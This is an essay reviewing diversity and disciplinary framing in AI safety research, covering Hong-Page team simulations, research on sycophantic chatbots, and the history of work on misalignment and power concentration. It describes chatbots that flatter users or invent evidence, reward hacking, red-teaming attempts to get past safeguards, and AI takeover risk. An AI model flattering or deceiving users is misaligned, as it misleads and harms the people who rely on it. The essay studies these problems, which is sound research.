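### Whom to ask, and how far to defer

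Developers who want to use what marginalised people know have to decide whom to consult and what to do when the people they consult disagree. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue that developers too often treat disagreement as noise. They discuss labelling training data, red-teaming, and choosing rules for a model to follow.

Suppose five people are checking a model's answers for privacy risks. One of them realises that an answer would identify someone if a reader combined it with another dataset. The others have never heard of that dataset, so they outvote the only person who is right. Fazelpour and Fleisher use a similar example to argue that disagreement matters for questions of fact as well as taste or values. The same could happen when a company chooses an alignment target by asking the public for rules and keeping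 only those with broad support. A rule that protects a small minority might fail because most people have never needed it.

Recruiting more people from the minority may not solve the problem. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that members of a marginalised group don't automatically have the relevant standpoint, and that a developer who assumes they do will be too confident in the results. They recommend working with community leaders and advocacy groups, asking people for their reasons, and letting them discuss their disagreements. This is sensible, though advocacy groups have an incentive to emphasise the harms they campaign against. The paper makes a philosophical argument that draws on earlier research about groups, and it doesn't test these methods in an alignment project. In *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage*, Jeong (2024) distinguishes the theory that varied groups have benefits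 from the claim that marginalised people know more, and evidence for one need not support the other.

Some people go further and say that outsiders should simply defer to marginalised people. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò objects that this can reinforce the hierarchies it is supposed to weaken. *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference* (Tilton and Toole) describes how a journalist who wasn't Black offered him a story she had been planning to write, because she had "no idea what it is like to be Black". But Táíwò is a philosophy professor, and his life may have little in common with the lives of the people in the story. An AI company looking for someone to defer to is likely to find people like him, because they are the easiest to reach.

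Tilton and Toole agree that deference is a mistake. They accept that deferring to climate scientists makes sense, since few people have time to learn climate science. But someone who thinks the truth about oppression is permanently closed to them has no reason to learn about it or ask critical questions. They argue instead for inclusion, in which marginalised people take part in the research. A safety team that included a former content moderator could check her claims against other evidence, and she could challenge the team's assumptions.

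Including members of a group doesn't settle who speaks for it when they disagree. Bright, who co-wrote the paper about John and the train pass, has proposed that a group's standpoint is whatever view would win a majority vote among its members. He worries that if people have to achieve a standpoint, academics will decide who has achieved it and choose those who already agree with them. He also appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a large majority is very likely to be right if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong.

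Critics reply that most members of a group can believe propaganda. Standpoint theory was originally meant to examine where a group's beliefs come from, and a vote would only record them. Defenders of the traditional view also deny that it imposes a fixed set of opinions, since a standpoint has to fit the group's experience and stay open to revision.

The choice between these accounts affects how to interpret the Seismic poll, in which every demographic group put existential risk last. If a standpoint is a majority view, the poll comes close to showing that marginalised groups consider other AI risks more pressing, but if a standpoint has to be achieved, the poll is only a starting point. Condorcet's theorem doesn't help much here, since nobody knows whether the average voter is more likely to be right than wrong about a catastrophe that has never happened.

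## Whether varied groups solve problems better

One argument for a more varied membership is that groups might solve problems better when their members think differently. This argument doesn't depend on marginalised people knowing more than others. Cognitive diversity is variety in the concepts, methods and rules of thumb that members of a group use. The best-known argument for its value comes from Hong and Page (2004), who found in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a team of randomly chosen problem solvers could beat a team of the best individual ones. Advocates have since cited the result to support a diversity requirement at the University of California, Los Angeles, and in a brief to the US Supreme Court.

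### A relay around a ring

Hong and Page's result comes mainly from a simulation. It uses a ring of 2,000 points, each representing a possible solution to a problem, with a random value up to 100 for how good that solution is. Each agent is a search rule made of three different jumps, such as 3, 7 and 12. Starting at point 100, this agent checks point 103 and moves there if the value is higher. It then checks the point 7 ahead of its current position, then 12, then 3 again, and stops when none of its jumps leads to a higher value. Jumps range from 1 to 12 and their order matters, so there are 1,320 possible agents.

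An agent's score is the average value it reaches from all 2,000 starting points. In a team, one agent searches until it gets stuck, the next continues from there, and they take turns until none can find an improvement. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, report that in the original experiment, teams of the ten best agents scored 92.56 and teams of ten random agents scored 94.53. When Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the experiment on 1,000 random rings with teams of nine, they got 92.53 and 94.82. The random team won 97.6% of the time, but only by about 2%.

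Teams of the best agents lose to random teams because their members are so alike. On one of the rings that Grim and colleagues tested, all nine of the best agents used the jumps 4 and 12, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. Random teams have more jumps to try. Reijula and Kuorikoski found that nearly half of the random teams had all 12 jumps among their members, so they could check every point within reach.

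### What the theorem proves

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the simulation. It assumes that agents never make a solution worse, that no agent always finds the best solution, and that exactly one agent has the highest average score. It also assumes that some agent in the pool can improve any solution short of the best. Less obviously, it requires that the agents agree on how good every solution is, that no two solutions are equally good, and that there are unlimited copies of each agent. If all this holds and the pool and teams are large enough, a random team will beat an equally large team of top scorers.

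Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example that meets the conditions. There are four solutions, a, b, c and d, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Call the three agents Ann, Bob and Cai. Ann can improve a to b and c to d. Bob can only improve b to c, and Cai can only improve a to b. Averaged over the four starting points, Ann scores 0.75 and the other two 0.69 each. From these rules one can work out how pairs would do:

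| Team | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ann and a copy of Ann | 0.75 |
| Ann and Cai | 0.75 |
| Bob and Cai | 0.81 |
| Ann and Bob | 1.00 |

Bob and Cai are the weaker agents, yet together they beat two copies of Ann. Cai can't help Ann, though they differ, because Ann can already do everything Cai can. Bob can help her because he can improve b, where she gets stuck. The copies also matter a great deal. Without them, an employer hiring two of the three would do best to choose Ann and Bob, which keeps the top scorer on the team. Romaniega proves a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity, without copies and with other assumptions he considers more realistic.

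### Thompson's objections and the replies

The mathematician Abigail Thompson showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the published theorem was false, though Page had written in a 2007 book that the truth of "diversity trumps ability" was "not a matter of dispute". The theorem failed because it allowed ties, so an agent could count as helping when it only swapped one solution for another that was equally good. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but Thompson argued that the repaired version does little more than restate its assumptions.

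She explained this with an example in which there are six agents and agent 1 is the best. A team picked by rolling a die 50 times will almost certainly include all six agents, which by assumption can always find the best solution together. A team made up of the 50 best agents from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly be 50 copies of agent 1, which by assumption sometimes fails. The first team does better, but the example fills 50 places from only six candidates, which employers don't do.

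Thompson also argued that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms, and has nothing to do with diversity. Hong and Page measured the diversity of two agents by counting the positions in which their jumps differ. By this measure, a random team of ten in her run had a diversity score of 131 out of a possible 135, and the ten best agents scored 120. If diversity were the cause, teams with the maximum diversity score should have performed better than random teams. Thompson built some, and they performed worse than the median random team.

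The reply is that this measure is poor because it treats the agents (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although they use the same three jumps. Grim and colleagues chose teams non-randomly to cover as many different jumps as possible, and these did significantly better than random teams. Daniel Singer, a co-author, also defended the role of diversity in a separate reply to Thompson. Grim and colleagues credit Page with a simple way to avoid one of her other objections, and Daniel Kuehn with showing that the rest do little to undermine how political theorists use the result.

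Kuehn's defence seems too generous when people use the theorem to choose a team, because the theorem depends on the copies. On the simulation, Thompson's critics have the better argument. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson concludes only that logic doesn't guarantee that picking the best individuals will produce the best team.

### When expertise carries over

On a random ring, knowing the value of one point does not help predict the value of the next. An agent that does well on one ring is therefore no more likely than other agents to do well on a different ring, and Grim and colleagues suggest that "luckiest" would describe the top scorers better than "best". Real experts, however, can use what they learned on one problem to solve similar ones.

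To allow for this, Grim and colleagues made the ring smoother. They gave random values only to scattered points, whose average spacing is called the smoothing factor, and drew straight lines between them. On smooth rings, agents that did well once tended to do well again. Once the factor passed 4, the team of top scorers narrowly beat the random team (76.0 against 75.6 out of 100 at a factor of 6). The random team regained its lead when the agents had more jumps to choose from, for instance when jumps could be as long as 24 at a factor of 8. Increasing team size also helped the random team relative to the top scorers.

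Reijula and Kuorikoski got a similar pattern by adding a staircase of rising values that agents could climb if they had the right jumps. Teams of top scorers beat random teams when the team was small and the staircase needed few different jumps. Random teams had a slight advantage when team size and the number of different jumps needed were both large.

Geller and Misiurewicz (2023), in *Ability and Diversity of Skills*, avoid the problem of copies with a simpler model. Suppose there are 20 possible skills, and two teammates each have two skills that work half the time. When only one of the 20 skills can solve a problem, the pair succeeds 10% of the time if their skills are all different and 7.5% if they have the same two. A stronger pair who share two skills that each work 70% of the time succeeds 9.1% of the time, so the varied pair does better on this hard problem. If all 20 skills could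 solve the problem, the stronger pair would do better, succeeding 99% of the time compared with 94%. Variety matters even more when a team has to block every line of attack, such as when protecting an AI model from people trying to misuse it.

### Averaging estimates

Groups also make predictions, and Page, in *Making the Difference*, argues that diverse groups have an advantage there too. The usual support for this is an identity known as the diversity prediction theorem. If t is the true value, sᵢ is each person's estimate and c is the average estimate, then:

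(c − t)² = average of (sᵢ − t)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

The group's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose three researchers estimate how many of 100 attempts to get past a model's safeguards will succeed. They say 10, 20 and 60, and the true number is 25. Their average is 30, so the group's squared error is 25. The members' squared errors are 225, 25 and 1,225, which average 491.7. The squared distances of their estimates from 30 are 400, 100 and 900, so the variance is 466.7. The theorem gives 25 = 491.7 − 466.7.

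More diversity doesn't always mean less error, despite the minus sign, because a new member changes both terms on the right. If a fourth researcher says 100, the variance rises to 1,268.8, but the average individual error rises to 1,775, and the group's squared error rises from 25 to 506.3. If the fourth researcher says 10, repeating an estimate the group already has, the variance falls to 425 and the group gets exactly the right answer. Romaniega accuses Page of a basic mathematical error in using the theorem to argue for diversity, and points out that ability and diversity play unequal roles in it. Small individual errors guarantee a small group error, but a large variance does not.

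In this example, a newcomer improves the average only by giving an estimate below 30. Someone who says 0 would be further off than two of the three existing members, but would still help because the group's average is too high. This is a good argument for recruiting people who tend to err in the opposite direction. If most people who study AI risk entered the field because they were already worried, their estimates may all be too high for the same reason, and asking more people like them won't fix that. But nobody knows the true value in advance, so nobody can be sure whether the group's average is too high or too low.

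### Keeping a minority idea alive

Groups can also lose good ideas by agreeing too soon. Wu's simulations of groups that ignore each other, described in the previous section, build on a model by Kevin Zollman. Zollman's model has a single community and varies how many colleagues' results each person sees.

As in Wu's simulations, people who all see the same unlucky results may give up on the better option for good. If they see only their neighbours' results, the unlucky ones spread slowly, so some people keep testing the better option, and their later successes can persuade the others to return to it. But a community with fewer links takes longer to agree. Michelini and Osorio note in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* that later researchers found the benefit of fewer links only when the problem is especially hard.

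Groups can also maintain a range of ideas in other ways. In *Better than best*, Wu (2024) found that groups whose members switch to a randomly chosen better solution they know of can outperform groups whose members always copy the best one. In *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, Gomez and Lazer (2019) ran simulations in which groups did best when they mixed people of different abilities. In the long run, though, it was better to keep people with similar knowledge together, because separate clusters preserved more variety across the network.

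AI safety is a small field where many people read the same forum, so one discouraging result could turn most of them against a promising method within days. Zollman's model gives funders a reason to support a few groups that work separately, but no particular reason to recruit people from different backgrounds, since his agents differ only in their starting beliefs and the results they happen to see. Isolation may even be part of why people first noticed AI risk.

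### Whether AI safety meets the conditions

The Hong–Page model fits some AI safety work quite well. In red-teaming, testers agree on what counts as success, and anyone can check whether an attack worked. When one tester runs out of ideas, another might succeed by writing in a different language or posing as a nurse. Red-teaming depends on trying many kinds of attack, and a varied team is likely to try more of them.

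The choice of which risks to study is a different kind of problem, because researchers don't agree on how to judge the answers. Someone who wants above all to prevent extinction would see moving ten people from work on discrimination to work on AI takeover as progress, while someone who gives priority to people already being harmed would see it as a step backwards. If the two took turns reassigning researchers, each would undo the other's changes.

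Michelini and Osorio simulated scientists who judge the same approaches by different standards. The scientists did best when they told one another about everything they had tried, including approaches they thought worthless, because an approach one scientist rejected could be useful to another. Under certain conditions, a moderate range of standards left them more satisfied than a single shared standard. Something similar happened in research on photosynthesis. Justus von Liebig wanted to grow more crops and Adolf Baeyer wanted to explain the role of formaldehyde, and later scientists with other aims reused parts of models like theirs. But the simulation measures success by each scientist's own standards, so it can't show that a varied field would choose the right priorities.

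Solutions to some of AI safety's technical problems are also hard to check. A researcher may have the right plan for controlling a system more capable than any that exists and still be unable to prove to her colleagues that it is right. *The more the merrier?* reports that large groups may not be the best choice for complex problems of this kind, and cites earlier findings that coordination takes more effort as teams grow. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reviews literature suggesting that diversity tends to matter more than ability for estimating a quantity, but less for solving difficult technical problems. If that pattern holds in AI safety, the field would gain more from variety among its forecasters than among its engineers.

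The relay also assumes that each agent understands exactly where the last one stopped. People from different disciplines often don't. In *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, Hankins, Muldoon and colleagues (2023) weigh this misunderstanding against the benefit of a wider search. Safety and ethics researchers have a more basic problem, because few of their papers engage with the other field at all. Recruiting people who think differently will bring few of these benefits if they never use one another's work.

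### From demographic to cognitive variety

The agents in Hong and Page's model have no gender, race or nationality. Anyone who uses the model to argue for recruiting more women or more Kenyans therefore has to show that these recruits would bring different methods and ideas.

There are reasons to expect varied groups to solve problems better. In *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021), Fazelpour and De-Arteaga draw on feminist philosophy and research on organisations to argue that people's situations affect which hypotheses they pursue and what expertise they have. They also warn that vague claims about diversity lead to badly designed experiments, and note that researchers have only recently begun to test whether more diverse teams build less biased AI systems.

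Evidence from AI safety suggests that demographic and cognitive variety are only loosely linked. Safety and ethics researchers have a similar demographic make-up but work very differently, so a good deal of cognitive variety can exist without demographic variety. The reverse is also possible, since women and men in the Seismic poll ranked the same risk last despite their different levels of concern. Neither comparison measured how well groups solve problems, and a poll of the public may not predict what trained researchers would do.

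Selection can weaken the link further. The main MATS track selects mostly for research and technical skills. A man from California and a woman from Nairobi who both get in have probably read many of the same papers and learned many of the same techniques. They may still notice different things outside work, but they could approach a coding problem as similarly as two of Hong and Page's top scorers.

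People who want more diversity can mean different things by it. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga describe three concepts, using a population in which one ethnic group makes up 40% and three others 20% each. Under an egalitarian concept, the most diverse committee would have a quarter of its members from each group. Under a representative concept, it would match the population, so someone has to decide which population to use. For AI safety, choosing computer science graduates would lead to a very different committee than choosing everyone AI might affect. A normic concept compares the committee with the group that has long held power, so a committee drawn mostly from an excluded minority could count as the most diverse.

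*Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* classifies Hong and Page's model as egalitarian, and warns against using evidence for one concept of diversity to support another. A field that matched the world's population might be fairer, or have a better claim to speak for the people AI affects, but the ring simulation is not evidence for either claim. To apply the simulation to recruitment, a fellowship would have to stop scoring applicants one at a time and ask what each could do that the people already chosen could not. An applicant's nationality might be a clue to that, but samples of her work would be a better one.

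## How computer science, mathematics and philosophy frame the problems

Researchers from different disciplines can share a worry about AI and still study different things. They learn in training what finished research looks like, such as a theorem, a test score, an experiment or a case study, and they tend to turn a broad worry into a problem that suits their methods. According to Bo and colleagues, the main approaches in AI safety and ethics favour technical methods, such as benchmarks and simulations, and often sideline studies of human participants.

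Researchers in several disciplines worry that people may come to depend on misleading AI advice. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Many people blame such cases on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its users.

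### One worry, four research problems

A computer scientist might look for the fault in the chatbot's reward. Companies train chatbots partly on preference data, which are people's judgements about which of several answers is better. They use these judgements to build a reward model that scores any answer, then adjust the chatbot to give high-scoring answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a chatbot more sycophantic. The usual reward model assumes that a rater's choice between answers A and B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

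P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The idealised version of training multiplies the chance of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the chances so that they add up to 1. Suppose a chatbot endorses a user's false belief half the time, and endorsements score one point more than corrections. With β = 1, it will endorse the belief 73% of the time after training. If it endorsed the belief only 1% of the time before training, it will do so just under 3% of the time afterwards.

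The team tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The team proposes subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief. No users took part, so the study can't show whether anyone believed the replies. It also needs questions with a known answer, which many requests for advice don't have.

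Chandra and colleagues formalised the worry by modelling a perfectly rational user. She starts out thinking that a false claim, such as that vaccines are dangerous, is 50% likely to be true. In each round she states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and tells her about one. Each piece of evidence has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot reports, or invents, whatever best supports the opinion she just stated. If she trusts it, each report in favour of the false claim multiplies the claim's odds by 1.5, so she becomes 99% confident in the claim once reports for it outnumber reports against it by 12.

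The team simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half the users became 99% confident of the falsehood. A chatbot restricted to true evidence misled fewer users, but it still misled some by choosing which truths to tell. Warning users also helped, though a moderately sycophantic chatbot still misled them more often than an impartial one. The simulation shows that a person needn't be gullible or lazy to end up like Torres. But the simulated users learn only from the chatbot, not from a friend or a doctor, so the results don't show how often real people are misled.

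A psychologist would want to observe real users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as 9% better. In a companion experiment, 804 people read about imaginary conflicts, and the first two effects were 62% and 28%.

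These experiments measured what people thought and intended after one exchange, so they can't show whether anyone later apologised or came to depend on the chatbot. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK trial of 2,302 people that came closer, because it asked participants whether they had acted on a chatbot's advice. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing personal matters such as their health with GPT-4o, 75% said they had followed its advice, but doing so did not improve their well-being.

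A researcher who studies institutions would start with the company. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) asks who decides to ship products that fail their tests. It argues that safety depends on a system of people, organisations and machines, and that purely technical experts can't replace experts in such systems. Cheng and colleagues note that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it drives engagement. A study of institutions could find out who saw the test results, who had the power to delay a release, and how managers weighed complaints against growth. It would depend on companies' records and employees' willingness to talk, and it couldn't measure how much a given answer misleads people.

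Researchers don't always propose remedies that use their discipline's usual methods. Dan Jurafsky, a co-author of the experiments on personal conflicts, told Stanford University (2026) that sycophancy "needs regulation and oversight". His team also found a technical fix, which was to make a model start its answer with "wait a minute". But a field that studied only rewards could work for years on making chatbots less agreeable without learning whether their users made better decisions.

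### Where the framings came from

The focus on rewards owes much to decision theory, which often describes an agent as a utility maximiser that gives every possible outcome a number and chooses the action with the highest expected value. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both wrote about highly capable AI as an existential risk. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

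In 2016 the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* translated such concerns into five technical problems:

- avoiding harmful side effects;
- preventing reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing the intended task;
- supervising systems whose work is hard for people to check;
- letting systems explore safely while they learn;
- keeping systems reliable when conditions change.

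Roytburg and Miller connect the paperclip example to side effects, and Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive AI to reward hacking. Computer scientists could study all five problems in small simulations without settling any philosophical argument about superintelligence.

The formula for preference data comes instead from a family of models that psychologists and economists developed in the twentieth century to explain how people choose. The models treat each choice as the result of a hidden score plus some randomness. This works well enough when raters broadly want the same thing, but a single score hides the difference between an answer that all raters find mediocre and one that half love and the other half hate.

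Machine learning contributed the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) found 32 papers that treat alignment as a matter of safety constraints, such as refusing harmful requests. The standards in these papers often come from existing datasets, and researchers seldom check whether they are valid or suit other populations. A benchmark can also miss some of the behavior it is meant to measure. Earlier tests of sycophancy, for example, counted how often a chatbot agreed with a user's explicit claim. Cheng and colleagues point out that a chatbot can also flatter a user by disagreeing with her, as when she says she thinks she did something wrong and it assures her she did the right thing.

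Moral philosophy influenced which problems seemed most important. Silva and Oduro trace AI safety's roots to consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and to total utilitarianism, which says the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. If future people count, extinction would be far worse than almost any other disaster, because it would prevent all their lives. Bad advice would then matter mainly if it harmed enormous numbers of people or weakened humanity's ability to control AI.

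These roots are weak evidence about what researchers believe today. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call it an oversimplification to say that safety researchers are all committed to strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most. People can also reject total utilitarianism and still prioritize preventing extinction, because extinction would kill everyone now alive.

### Early calls for other disciplines

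Some safety researchers saw the limits of their own training early on. Irving and Askell, both then at OpenAI, argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that if AI systems are to learn human values by asking people questions, someone has to find out how well people answer. They focused on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that telling the truth is the best way to win. A good judge could then reach correct answers she would not have found alone, but a biased judge might reward whichever system exploited her biases.

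AI systems couldn't yet hold such debates, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as the debaters. In one informal trial, two experts argued about a question in theoretical computer science, with one of them lying. A layperson who was present throughout sided with the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest expert never noticed. In a second debate, letting the judge ask questions fixed the problem. Irving and Askell admitted that success with human debaters might not carry over to AI, partly because people may be worse at lying. OpenAI began hiring social scientists to run the experiments.

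This was an invitation to help with a problem that machine-learning researchers had already defined. Lazar and Nelson questioned that definition in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies AI together with the people and organisations around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. They also noted that companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems.

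That November, a Stanford HAI workshop on sociotechnical AI safety brought safety researchers together with people who study fairness, accountability and ethics. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund complained that the broader agenda confused threats to civilisation with arguments about whom AI-generated pictures depict. That is a fair objection to treating all harms as equally serious, but it doesn't refute Lazar and Nelson's claim about method, because a company's decisions can also affect the risk of extinction.

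### What researchers say about studying people

In *Studying People to Study AI*, published in August 2026, Bo and colleagues asked researchers why they so rarely study human participants. They surveyed 93 people and interviewed 17 of them. About 71% of the survey respondents worked or studied at universities, and only 7.5% worked in industry. Respondents had been in the field for an average of 4.4 years.

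Survey respondents reported how often they used various methods with human participants and how much they would like to use them. In every discipline, they wanted to do more of this research than they did, especially studies in real-world settings. This is easy to say, however, since they weren't asked what they would give up to make time for it.

Participants also rated how useful different methods would be for studying four risks: programmers losing their skills, minority languages disappearing, AI tools making biased decisions, and human extinction. Sociotechnical researchers, who mostly come from the social sciences, rated methods involving people 0.74 points higher than other methods on a five-point scale. The gap was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers. Yet researchers from different disciplines didn't differ significantly in how serious they considered the risks. In this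 sample, training seems to have affected how people wanted to study a risk more than how much they worried about it.

The survey then asked how much various barriers had hindered research with people, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time came first, with an average of 2.6 across all disciplines. Technical and sociotechnical researchers gave similar ratings to some other barriers and very different ratings to the rest:

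| Barrier | Technical | Sociotechnical |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Lack of participants | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Ethics approval | 1.6 | 0.7 |

The interviews help explain these numbers. One researcher lost a grant and couldn't run a study estimated to cost $300,000, while another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Some supervisors discouraged students from working with human participants. One doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in" the topics that mattered to them while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

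People who agreed to be interviewed probably already liked this kind of research, and everyone on the research team has done it. Bo and colleagues think they missed the strongest sceptics and that the real divide is therefore wider than the one they found. They also warn against "human-washing", in which researchers add a few participants to make weak work look well grounded.

### The defence of technical methods

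Technical researchers have good reasons for many of their preferences. Benchmarks, for example, let one team build on another's work. Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy questions that an earlier team had published, and anyone can put the same questions to new models. Trials with people are too slow to keep up with new models. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time Luettgau and colleagues reported their results on GPT-4o.

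Formal work can reveal errors in assumptions that seem too obvious to check. Chandra and colleagues showed that a chatbot can be unsafe even if it never states a falsehood, and that a warning may not protect even a rational user. Shapira and colleagues proved that a reward model can score correction above agreement even when raters usually prefer agreement, because a few very strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

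Social science has problems too. Psychology went through a replication crisis when many published findings failed to hold up in repeated experiments. A policy manager interviewed by Bo and colleagues called existing trials of how people interact with AI "really methodologically poorly designed". Even in Cheng and colleagues' careful experiments, the effects on people's judgements and intentions were less than half as large for real conflicts as for imaginary ones.

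These are good arguments for using technical methods, but not for using them alone. Bo and colleagues give the example of explainable AI. Researchers in that field built tools to explain AI systems' decisions because they assumed that explanations would help people decide better. User studies later found that explanations could make people rely on AI too much and decide worse. Researchers could have improved their scores on an explanation benchmark every year without discovering this.

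### Separating training from demography

The mix of disciplines in a field affects its gender balance, because in most Western countries men earn most of the degrees in computer science and physics, while women earn most of those in psychology. A field that hired 80 computer scientists, 20% of them women, and 20 psychologists, 75% of them women, would have 31 women among its 100 members even if gender played no part in hiring. If it hired 40 computer scientists and 60 psychologists instead, it would have 53.

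If such a field neglected studies of users, a critic might blame the shortage of women when the cause was the shortage of psychologists. Hiring more women from computer science would improve the field's gender balance, but they would have learned the same methods as the men. To correct a skew due to training, Bo and colleagues suggest joint supervision by people from different disciplines, fellowships with a track for research on people, and grants that cover its higher costs. Social scientists would also need a say in choosing the research questions, or they might only help collect better preference data.

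Even among people with the same training, gender can affect which methods they choose. One woman in a highly theoretical group told Bo and colleagues that she avoided human studies because colleagues would think she was doing "'woman' research". Hiring more women into her group might not lead to more human studies unless her colleagues also came to respect them.

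## Why misalignment came before power concentration

AI safety researchers studied misalignment for about two decades before many of them took up power concentration. One possible explanation is that people who have spent their lives in stable democracies, often in well-paid technical jobs, don't worry much about who will control powerful AI. The history only partly fits this explanation. The field's founders described the danger of power concentration early but ranked it below misalignment, and the people who later gave it more weight came largely from the same networks.

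### How large the gap is

The most specific figures come from *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation in the effective altruism movement. 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration, some of them part time. As of September 2025, it knew of one public round of grants, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. Three dozen people would be about 3% of the 1,100 or so full-time equivalents in AI safety that year. In 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, estimated that the effective altruism and AI safety communities still put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into extreme power concentration.

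Both estimates come from people who want more work on the problem. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours guide, is one of the few specialists in it. But the gap is so large that it would remain even if they had exaggerated it a good deal.

Part of the gap comes from division of labour, since courts, competition authorities and political scientists already work on more ordinary concentrations of power. Caution explains another part. 80,000 Hours rates the problem among the most pressing in the world, yet advises most people to keep it in mind rather than work on it directly. Detailed research on how to seize power with AI could give someone ideas or start a scramble to do so first. Some remedies could also shift the danger elsewhere. Closer government oversight of AI companies, for example, would make it harder for an executive to seize power but might make it easier for an official. This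 caution is reasonable, but it can't explain why so few people had examined the problem in the first place.

### What the founders wrote

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both described the risk of power concentration more than twenty years ago. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom warned that the creators of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds, might build it to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. He listed this danger before the possibility that well-meaning programmers would build the paperclip machine by mistake. In *What is a Singleton?* he discussed worlds with a single authority that nobody else can threaten, which could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine.

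In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed as a safeguard that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act where those wishes agreed. He called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no bigger vote than anyone else, and in one heading he told them to avoid "hijacking the destiny of humankind".

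Yet he also thought that arguing about whose wishes an AI should follow was mostly a distraction. He thought the hard part was designing a system that would keep any chosen goal without wiping out humanity by accident. He compared people who debated the goal first to revolutionaries who sit in cafés writing constitutions. He thought careless designers would fail at the technical problem and were "just gonna kill ya", so they were unlikely to become tyrants.

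At least one outsider, the University of Wisconsin computer scientist Bill Hibbard, objected at the time to the approach of Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute (SIAI). In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Hibbard called it a fundamental error to ignore the political process. Yudkowsky challenged him to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would make a good outcome more likely. Hibbard replied on their mailing list that his case for regulation rested on how likely unsafe AI was without it.

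Two years later, in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) argued that Yudkowsky's plan made sense only if the institute built advanced AI before anyone else. He doubted that the institute could beat Google, IBM or the US Department of Defense. Even if it did, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten the researchers with prison if they carried on.

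The founders had seen the danger, and a critic had told them that they were neglecting politics. That critic, Hibbard, was a male computer scientist at an American university, as many AI safety researchers have been since. His is only one case, but it shows that people with similar backgrounds can disagree sharply about what to study.

### Whether steering has to come first

The best defence of the founders' ranking is that people can't use an AI to seize power if they can't steer it. Yudkowsky wrote that without a technical solution, the designer's intentions would be "irrelevant to the outcome". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of his proposal, recommends it only for people who are extremely confident they can align an advanced system with a complicated target.

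A simple model shows when this defence works. Let s be the chance that people can steer the first very powerful AI system, t the chance of an AI takeover if they can't, and m the chance that a small group seizes power if they can. The total risk is then:

Risk = (1 − s) × t + s × m

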